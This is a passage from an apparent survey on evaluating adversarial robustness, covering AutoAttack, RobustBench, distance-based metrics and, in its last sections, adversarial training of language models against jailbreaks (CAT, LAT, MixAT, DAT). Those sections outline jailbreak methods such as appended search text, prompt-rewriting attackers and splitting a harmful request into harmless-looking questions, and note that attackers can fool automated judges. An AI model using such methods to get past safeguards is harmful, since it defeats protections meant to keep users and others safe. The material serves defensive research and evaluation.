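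The third attack is FAB, the minimum-norm attack that repeatedly projects onto a linear approximation of the boundary. AutoAttack only checks whether the perturbation FAB finds fits within ε. FAB also targets nine wrong classes in turn, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of classes. Its perturbations end on or very near the boundary, so a slight change in a randomised classifier's network can undo the error. Croce and Hein therefore leave FAB out when they test such classifiers.

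Square Attack, the last of the four, uses the network's output scores but no gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues designed it as a random search in *Square Attack* (2019). At each step it changes the perturbation in a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink over the run on a fixed schedule. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) notes that the attack always uses the maximum perturbation size, so it doesn't use queries on small perturbations. In AutoAttack, it can use up to 5,000 queries per image.

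The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of four networks under each attack. The ℓ∞ radius is about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. Atzmon and colleagues trained the second network, and Xiao and colleagues trained the third.

| Network | No perturbation | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
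| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

On the first network, the three gradient-based attacks give results within half a point of each other. On the second, cross-entropy gradients are almost all zero because of the scale of the logits, and dividing the logits by a constant makes PGD effective again. FAB is the strongest single attack on that network, but it finds no errors on the third. A minimum-norm search is therefore a useful additional check in a fixed-radius test, though gradient masking can make it fail too.

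Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks from published papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used PGD with 180 restarts.

### What RobustBench reports

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a leaderboard built around this test. It fixes the radius at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Each entry gives accuracy without perturbation, accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached. It also lists the architecture and whether training used additional data. The leaderboard omits certified accuracy because it is often far below the true robust accuracy.

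Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier from their leaderboard so that one automatic test stays reliable: those whose input gradients are generally zero, those with random components, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input. They admit that these rules may bias the leaderboard, but prefer that to accepting defences whose robustness they would badly overestimate.

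AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. The rule came from tests on the network of Xiao and colleagues, where Square Attack did better than the other three attacks. Running it with 30 restarts instead of one lowered the accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

The fixed radii come from earlier papers. Croce and colleagues explain that the radii should be small enough to leave the true label of every image unchanged. Because the radius is fixed, the leaderboard measures one point on each network's curve of robust accuracy against radius. Croce and colleagues recognise that MMA training instead aims for robustness adapted to each input, and they mention such goals in a footnote to the entry.

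### Two curves that cross

Two of the networks that Ding and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 show how much the choice of radius matters. The table gives their robust accuracy in per cent, with radii in units of 1/255.

| Test radius | PGD training at 8/255 | PGD training at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.14 | 68.86 |
| 4 | 67.73 | 57.99 |
| 8 | 46.47 | 46.09 |
| 12 | 26.63 | 33.64 |
| 16 | 12.33 | 22.73 |
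| 20 | 4.69 | 13.37 |
| 24 | 1.56 | 7.01 |
| 28 | 0.62 | 3.32 |
| 32 | 0.22 | 1.54 |

These networks would score almost the same on a benchmark at radius 8/255. The second is 7 points more accurate at 12/255 but 16 points less accurate without a perturbation. If accuracy changes linearly between the measured radii, their accuracy curves cross at about 8.2/255.

Each network's mean distance is the area under its curve. The trapezoid rule approximates this area by multiplying the width of each interval by the average accuracy at its two ends. For the first network, the interval from 0 to 4/255 contributes (0.8514 + 0.6773)/2 × 4/255, or 3.06/255. The eight intervals add up to about 8.1/255 for the first network and about 8.8/255 for the second, so the second is more robust by this measure.

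The median gives the opposite ranking, at about 7.3/255 for the first network and 6.7/255 for the second. The second network has more images with very large distances, which raise the mean but not the median. It also misclassifies 31% of images without any perturbation, compared with 15% for the first. Leaving out these images, whose distance is zero, would raise the means to 9.5/255 and 12.7/255, a larger increase for the less accurate network.

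These distances come from attacks, so they are overestimates. The two networks differ by only 0.38 points at 8/255, or 38 images in 10,000, and AutoAttack has changed other results by much more. A stronger attack could change their order both at 8/255 and in mean distance. By the same calculation, MMA-32 has a mean distance of 8.9/255 and TRADES, on a larger network, 9.3/255. MMA training was meant to increase the average distance, but its lead over PGD training at 16/255 is too small to be reliable.

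### The case for reporting distances

Liang and colleagues argue that robust accuracy at one preset radius is often a bad measure of robustness. They found no rigorous justification for the usual radii and suspect that researchers chose them by habit. Perturbations must leave the true label unchanged, but many other radii would also meet that requirement. A network with higher robust accuracy than another at one radius can also have lower robust accuracy at a different radius. Liang and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness may arise partly because different networks are most robust at different radii.

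Distances also show which inputs are weak. At 8/255, robust accuracy treats an image 0.1/255 from an error the same as one 7.9/255 away.

Finally, they argue that when ε is much larger than an image's minimal distance, a test may need many attacks to cover the many different perturbations that cause an error, because different attacks tend to find different kinds. An image can also have several smallest perturbations, but they are all the same size, so it doesn't matter which one the search finds. Liang, Liang and colleagues make the same case in a shorter workshop paper, *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*.

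This is a good argument for exact distances, but estimated distances still depend on the attack used to find them. Liang and colleagues compared FAB with PWCF, their own general-purpose solver, on 88 CIFAR-10 images. The two gave similar average distances for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. But for ℓ1, the median distance was 10.5 with FAB and 7.3 with PWCF, so FAB alone would have overestimated the median by more than 40%. They also found that APGD and FAB often reach their best results only after AutoAttack's default number of steps, so stopping too early weakens both the search for the worst-case loss and the search for the smallest perturbation.

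A fixed radius is useful for testing a specific claim of robustness. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model, which states what an attacker may do, as part of the defence, because nobody can test the claim without one. If the designers of a defence claim robustness up to ℓ2 radius 1.5, a perturbation of length 2 doesn't refute them, so robust accuracy at 1.5 is the right measure rather than mean distance. This argument is weaker for image benchmarks, where the radius rarely comes from a real attacker's limits. Carlini and colleagues say that norm limits don't match real threats well, although they consider them useful for research.

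A yes-or-no test also takes less compute, since it can stop at the first error it finds within ε, while a search for the distance has to keep looking for a closer one. This advantage disappears when the whole curve is needed. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gets the curve from one run of a minimum-norm attack, but with a fixed-radius attack it has to search over ε for each image.

Finally, a mean can hide many inputs with distances near zero, as it does for the network trained at 16/255. This problem comes from summarising the distances in one number, and publishing the full curve avoids it.

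### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Bunzel describes RobustBench as still the most widely used benchmark but criticises it for lacking ordinarily trained networks for comparison. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) complain in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that some papers report an attack's success rate at a fixed radius and others report median distances, so readers can't compare the results. They add that papers allow attacks different amounts of computation, and that software libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. They consider these problems more urgent now that the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, since a fragile model could pass a weak test.

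Scionis and colleagues measured how much rankings depend on the radius by changing ε from the RobustBench value for 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks. Under ℓ2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places. However, they observed only one pair of ℓ∞ curves crossing at a radius larger than the benchmark's, so most of the ℓ∞ changes seem to occur at smaller radii.

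They also compared their combinations of minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack over the whole curve, running AutoAttack at ten radii and interpolating between them. With 12,000 passes through the network per image, the combinations did at least as well on 12 of 13 new networks for ℓ2 and 10 of 13 for ℓ∞. For ℓ2, 4,000 passes were enough to match or beat AutoAttack on 12 networks, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 at a single radius. A good estimate of the distances therefore need not take more passes than a yes-or-no test at one radius.

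Scionis and colleagues propose the *Defense Optimality Index* to rank networks without choosing ε. For each image, they take the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieves, and they treat these distances as those of an ideal network. The index is a real network's mean distance divided by the ideal network's mean distance. Suppose that network A has distances 0 and 6 on two images and network B has 2 and 3. The ideal network has distances 2 and 6, with a mean of 4, so A scores 3/4 = 0.75 and B scores 2.5/4 = 0.625. Because every network has the same denominator, the index ranks networks by mean distance. A therefore ranks above B even though it misclassifies the first image without any perturbation.

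## Perturbations without a natural size: transformations, perceptual distance and text

Ranking networks by mean distance requires a measure of size for every perturbation, while the worst-case loss requires only a set of permitted perturbations and a way to search it. This makes little difference when the set is a norm ball, because the same norm measures the perturbation and defines the set. It matters when an attacker can rotate an image, cover part of it or rewrite a sentence, because these changes have no natural size.

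### Rotations, shifts and patches

Norms can be a very poor measure of how much a simple transformation changes a picture's appearance. If a picture consists of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The ℓ∞ size of this change is 1, the largest possible, although the picture looks almost the same.

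If the attacker can only rotate the image, the angle can replace the norm, and the minimal distance is the smallest angle that causes an error. If the attacker can also shift the image, defining a minimal distance requires deciding how many pixels of shift count as much as one degree of rotation. Defining the worst-case loss requires only the permitted ranges. With rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, there are 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 combinations of whole degrees and whole pixels, and an attack can try them all.

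A patch attacker may replace everything inside a small square. A 5 × 5 square fits into a 32 × 32 image in 784 positions, and for each one PGD can change only the pixels inside the square. If the patch's area is used as the size of the perturbation, the smallest size that causes an error is a whole number of pixels. Most small changes in the parameters θ leave that number unchanged, so it gives training no gradient. The worst-case loss still has a gradient, because Danskin's theorem doesn't require the set of allowed perturbations to be a ball.

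### Unions of several norm balls

Sizes in different norms are not comparable either. For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and the input (1, 0.5), the minimal distance is 0.71 in ℓ∞, 1 in ℓ2 and 1.25 in ℓ1. The ℓ∞ distance never exceeds the other two, so we can't identify the most dangerous attacker by picking the smallest number.

Suppose the attacker may use any perturbation within ℓ∞ radius 0.5, ℓ2 radius 0.8 or ℓ1 radius 1.1. The lowest scores in the three balls are 1.5, 1 and 0.6, so the worst-case loss over their union is log(1 + exp(−0.6)), or 0.44. One can also define a distance for this attacker as the factor by which all three balls must grow before one of them contains an error. That factor is 1.14, and the ℓ1 ball is the first to contain an error. With an ℓ1 radius of 0.9, the factor would be 1.25, and the ℓ2 ball would be first. This distance depends on first choosing the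 three radii, which are already enough to define the worst-case loss.

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter trained CIFAR-10 networks for radii of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. These limits allow very different perturbations. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 0.03 is within the ℓ∞ limit but has an ℓ1 size of 92, while changing 12 values by 1 is within the ℓ1 limit but has an ℓ2 size of 3.5.

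They compared three ways to use such a union in training:

- MAX runs PGD separately in each ball and trains on the perturbation with the highest loss.
- AVG trains on all three perturbations, so it minimises the sum of the three losses instead of the largest.
- Multi steepest descent (MSD) runs a single search. At every step it tries one move for each norm, projects each result onto the corresponding ball, and continues from the one with the highest loss.

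The table shows accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images. An image counts in the last column only if it withstood every attack.

| Training | No perturbation | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| PGD, ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| MAX | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
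| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

MAX would find the exact worst case if each PGD run found its own maximum, yet it did 12 points worse than MSD. On MNIST the gap was 16 points (42.1% for MAX and 58.4% for MSD). Nearly all the MNIST networks kept more than 50% accuracy under gradient-based attacks, but a gradient-free attack broke many of those trained with MAX and AVG, a sign of gradient masking. So even when a set of perturbations is easy to write down, whether training works can depend on how the set is searched.

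Maini and colleagues also mention a network that Tramèr and Boneh trained in 2019 against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations together with rotations and shifts, a combination that no single norm covers.

### A radius that was probably too large

Perceptual distance is meant to measure how different two images look. One version feeds both images to a pretrained network such as AlexNet, collects the outputs of its layers, and takes the ℓ2 distance between the two collections. This gives every perturbation a size, so both definitions apply. The computation is difficult because there is no formula for projecting onto a ball defined by this distance. Liang and colleagues designed their solver, PWCF, to work without projections. It needs only a distance that is differentiable almost everywhere, but it can be about ten times slower than APGD at maximising the loss, so they consider it a poor fit for training.

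They first checked the solver, PWCF, on two unusual norms, ℓ1.5 and ℓ8, using each definition to test the other. They estimated the minimal distance for 60 images and then searched for errors within 0.8 and 1.2 times that distance. With an exact solver, accuracy would be 100% at the smaller radius and 0% at the larger one. With PWCF, it was 98% and 13% for ℓ1.5, and 93% and 1% for ℓ8. The 13% are failures of the fixed-radius search, since PWCF had already found errors for those images within the larger radius.

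For the perceptual distance, Liang and colleagues tested a network from an earlier project on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. That project had set the radius at 0.5 and apparently used it in training too. Their estimates of the minimal distance for 85 images were all far below 0.5.

At radius 0.5, PWCF broke the network on all 5,000 validation images. The project's own three attacks, with the same loss, succeeded on 38.5%, 56.8% and 97.0% of them, so the weakest attack would have made the network look fairly robust. The distances showed how far the radius was from a useful value, which even the correct robust accuracy of 0% would not have shown.

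Liang and colleagues conclude that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable radius. The distances alone don't prove this, because a fragile network has small distances whatever radius one chooses. Human viewers would have to judge whether perturbations of size 0.5 leave the visible class unchanged. But if the network was trained at 0.5, the radius was too large for that training to make the network robust, much as 24/255 was for PGD training on CIFAR-10.

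### From prompts to embeddings

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converts each token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Its layers turn the embeddings into activations and finally into probabilities for the next token. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway.

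Adversarial training against jailbreaks needs a search over prompts. Tokens are discrete, so a small gradient step doesn't lead from one text to another, and the search has to test many candidates. R2D2, a 2024 method, trains a model on harmful requests to which such a search has appended text. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example.

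Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), perturbs the embeddings instead. The attack looks for the perturbation that makes a given harmful answer most likely:

maximise log p(harmful answer | x + δ) subject to ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i

Here x is the sequence of embeddings for a harmful prompt, and every token has its own ball. The radius is between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average size of an embedding, depending on the model. Training then minimises

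−log p(safe answer | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(useful answer | ordinary prompt)

Each update has four steps:

1. Take a harmful prompt with a safe and a harmful answer, and convert the prompt into embeddings.
2. Run ten gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely, keeping each token's perturbation within its ball.
3. Hold δ fixed and compute the first two terms of the loss.
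4. Add the third term on ordinary conversations, and update the parameters.

Without the third term, a model could minimise the loss by refusing everything. The second term needs a limit because a logarithm has no lower bound. Reducing the probability of a harmful answer from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss by 4.6, as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.01, although the first reduction matters far less. CAT therefore almost stops rewarding improvements beyond a cutoff. Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly justify the update, for the same reason as in BETA.

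CAT makes each adversarial example with ten forward and ten backward passes, about 128 times fewer than R2D2. CAPO, a variant that doesn't need the ordinary conversations, took 299 times fewer passes than R2D2 over the whole training run. On Zephyr-7B, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt succeeded on 40% of requests after R2D2 and 10% after CAT, though the test had only 40 requests. On two other models, this attack still succeeded often after CAT. Fine-tuning without perturbations gave no robustness, so the method depends on them.

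### Perturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the perturbation deeper in the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a part f, which turns text into activations, and a part g, which turns activations into an answer. The parameters then minimise

loss of g(f(x) + δ) on the safe answer

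while PGD chooses δ to lower the loss on a harmful one. In practice they perturbed four layers at once, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. They hypothesise that activations represent more abstract features than the input does, so that training there can better remove the mechanisms behind harmful answers. They chose the limits by trying several values, since nothing about the text determines the right radius.

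On Llama-3-8B, they combined LAT with embedding perturbations and ordinary refusal training. An automated search for text to append succeeded on 19.7% of requests against the original model, 3.9% after refusal training alone and 0.9% after the combination. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. These results don't separate the effect of LAT from that of the embedding perturbations. On Llama-2-7B, the combination took 9 times as many passes as refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as the combination.

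The main argument for continuous perturbations is still that searching over prompts takes a lot of computation. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also makes this argument. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) further reduces the computation needed for latent training, but it tests language models only as classifiers and leaves open-ended answers to future work.

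### Why the ball does not match what users can write

A ball around the embeddings of a prompt contains almost no other text. If all embeddings had the average length, another token's embedding would be within a radius of 0.1 only if the angle between the two was below about 6 degrees. *MixAT* (2025) notes that perturbed embeddings generally don't correspond to any tokens. Training on them therefore defends the model against many inputs that no user can type.

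The ball also leaves out most of what users can type. It keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it can't contain a prompt with an added sentence. A translation or a rewording can have the same meaning and entirely different embeddings. The minimal distance in embedding space has the same problem, because a jailbreak may be far from the original request and still be easy to write. Experiments show that CAT helps against added text, but the definition of the ball doesn't guarantee it.

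For half of the training batches, MixAT, the method this paper introduces, rephrases the harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the new version. The perturbation set becomes a collection of balls around different texts, and the worst-case loss can be taken over this set without measuring how far apart the texts are.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) goes further in this direction. Its method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can generate prompts to fit a given answer, to write varied prompts for each harmful answer in the training data. It then trains on the most effective prompts with CAT. DAT sets ε to infinity and limits only the number of attack steps. The true worst-case loss over all possible embeddings would be useless as a target, so the search determines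 how far the perturbations go.

The table shows how often at least one of several attacks succeeded on Llama-3-8B.

| Training | Test in *MixAT*, 40 requests | Test by Hu and colleagues, 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 90.0% | 100% |
| CAT | 82.5% | 88% |
| LAT | 40.0% (released model), 67.5% (retrained) | 94% |
| MixAT, with some searched text | 15.0% | 77% |
| DAT | – | 36% |

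MixAT's result rises from 15% to 77% mainly because the second test includes an attack that generates prompts with a diffusion model. This attack alone accounts for the 77%. It also favours DAT, which trains on prompts from the same kind of generator. Against the other four attacks, DAT was no better overall than CAT on this model, but it was better on the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

Training for robustness also made the model less useful. In the MixAT test, the original Llama-3-8B answered 98% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It answered 48.4% after CAT and 47.6% after MixAT with searched text.

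### Defining and measuring success

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness is harder to define, achieve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. A norm ball made sense for images because the correct answer depends on the input. Turning a picture of a cat into one of a dog is not an attack, so the perturbation has to be small. A harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt, so the attacker has no reason to stay close to any original text. Researchers therefore almost always leave the attacker unbounded, and the ball in CAT or LAT is a training device that doesn't describe a real limit on the attacker.

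What counts as an error, the other half of both definitions, is also unclear for language models. A classifier is wrong when its answer doesn't match the label, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers usually let another language model judge the answers. Rando and colleagues point out that such judges are less reliable than people, that many count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, and that attackers can fool them. Sheshadri and colleagues checked by hand and found that, in some cases, most of the successes their judge reported may have been false. Attack success rates for language models can therefore be too high as well as too low.

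Automated search is also weaker for language models than for images. Automated attacks on image models find more damaging perturbations than people do, but human experts still outperformed automated searches on language models when Rando and colleagues wrote. A low success rate for an automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a language model is safe. Rando and colleagues add that nobody can formally analyse the security that latent-space training provides.

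They also discuss opposing views. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs and never has to tell a cat from a dog. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Another view is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true in the average case but see little improvement in the worst case.

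For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend narrower problems with precise definitions. Attacks limited to a fixed-length prefix or to bounded changes to a sentence would be examples. With such a limit and an exact rule for what counts as a harmful answer, researchers could again define a robust error. If the limit is a number that can vary, they could also define a minimal distance.
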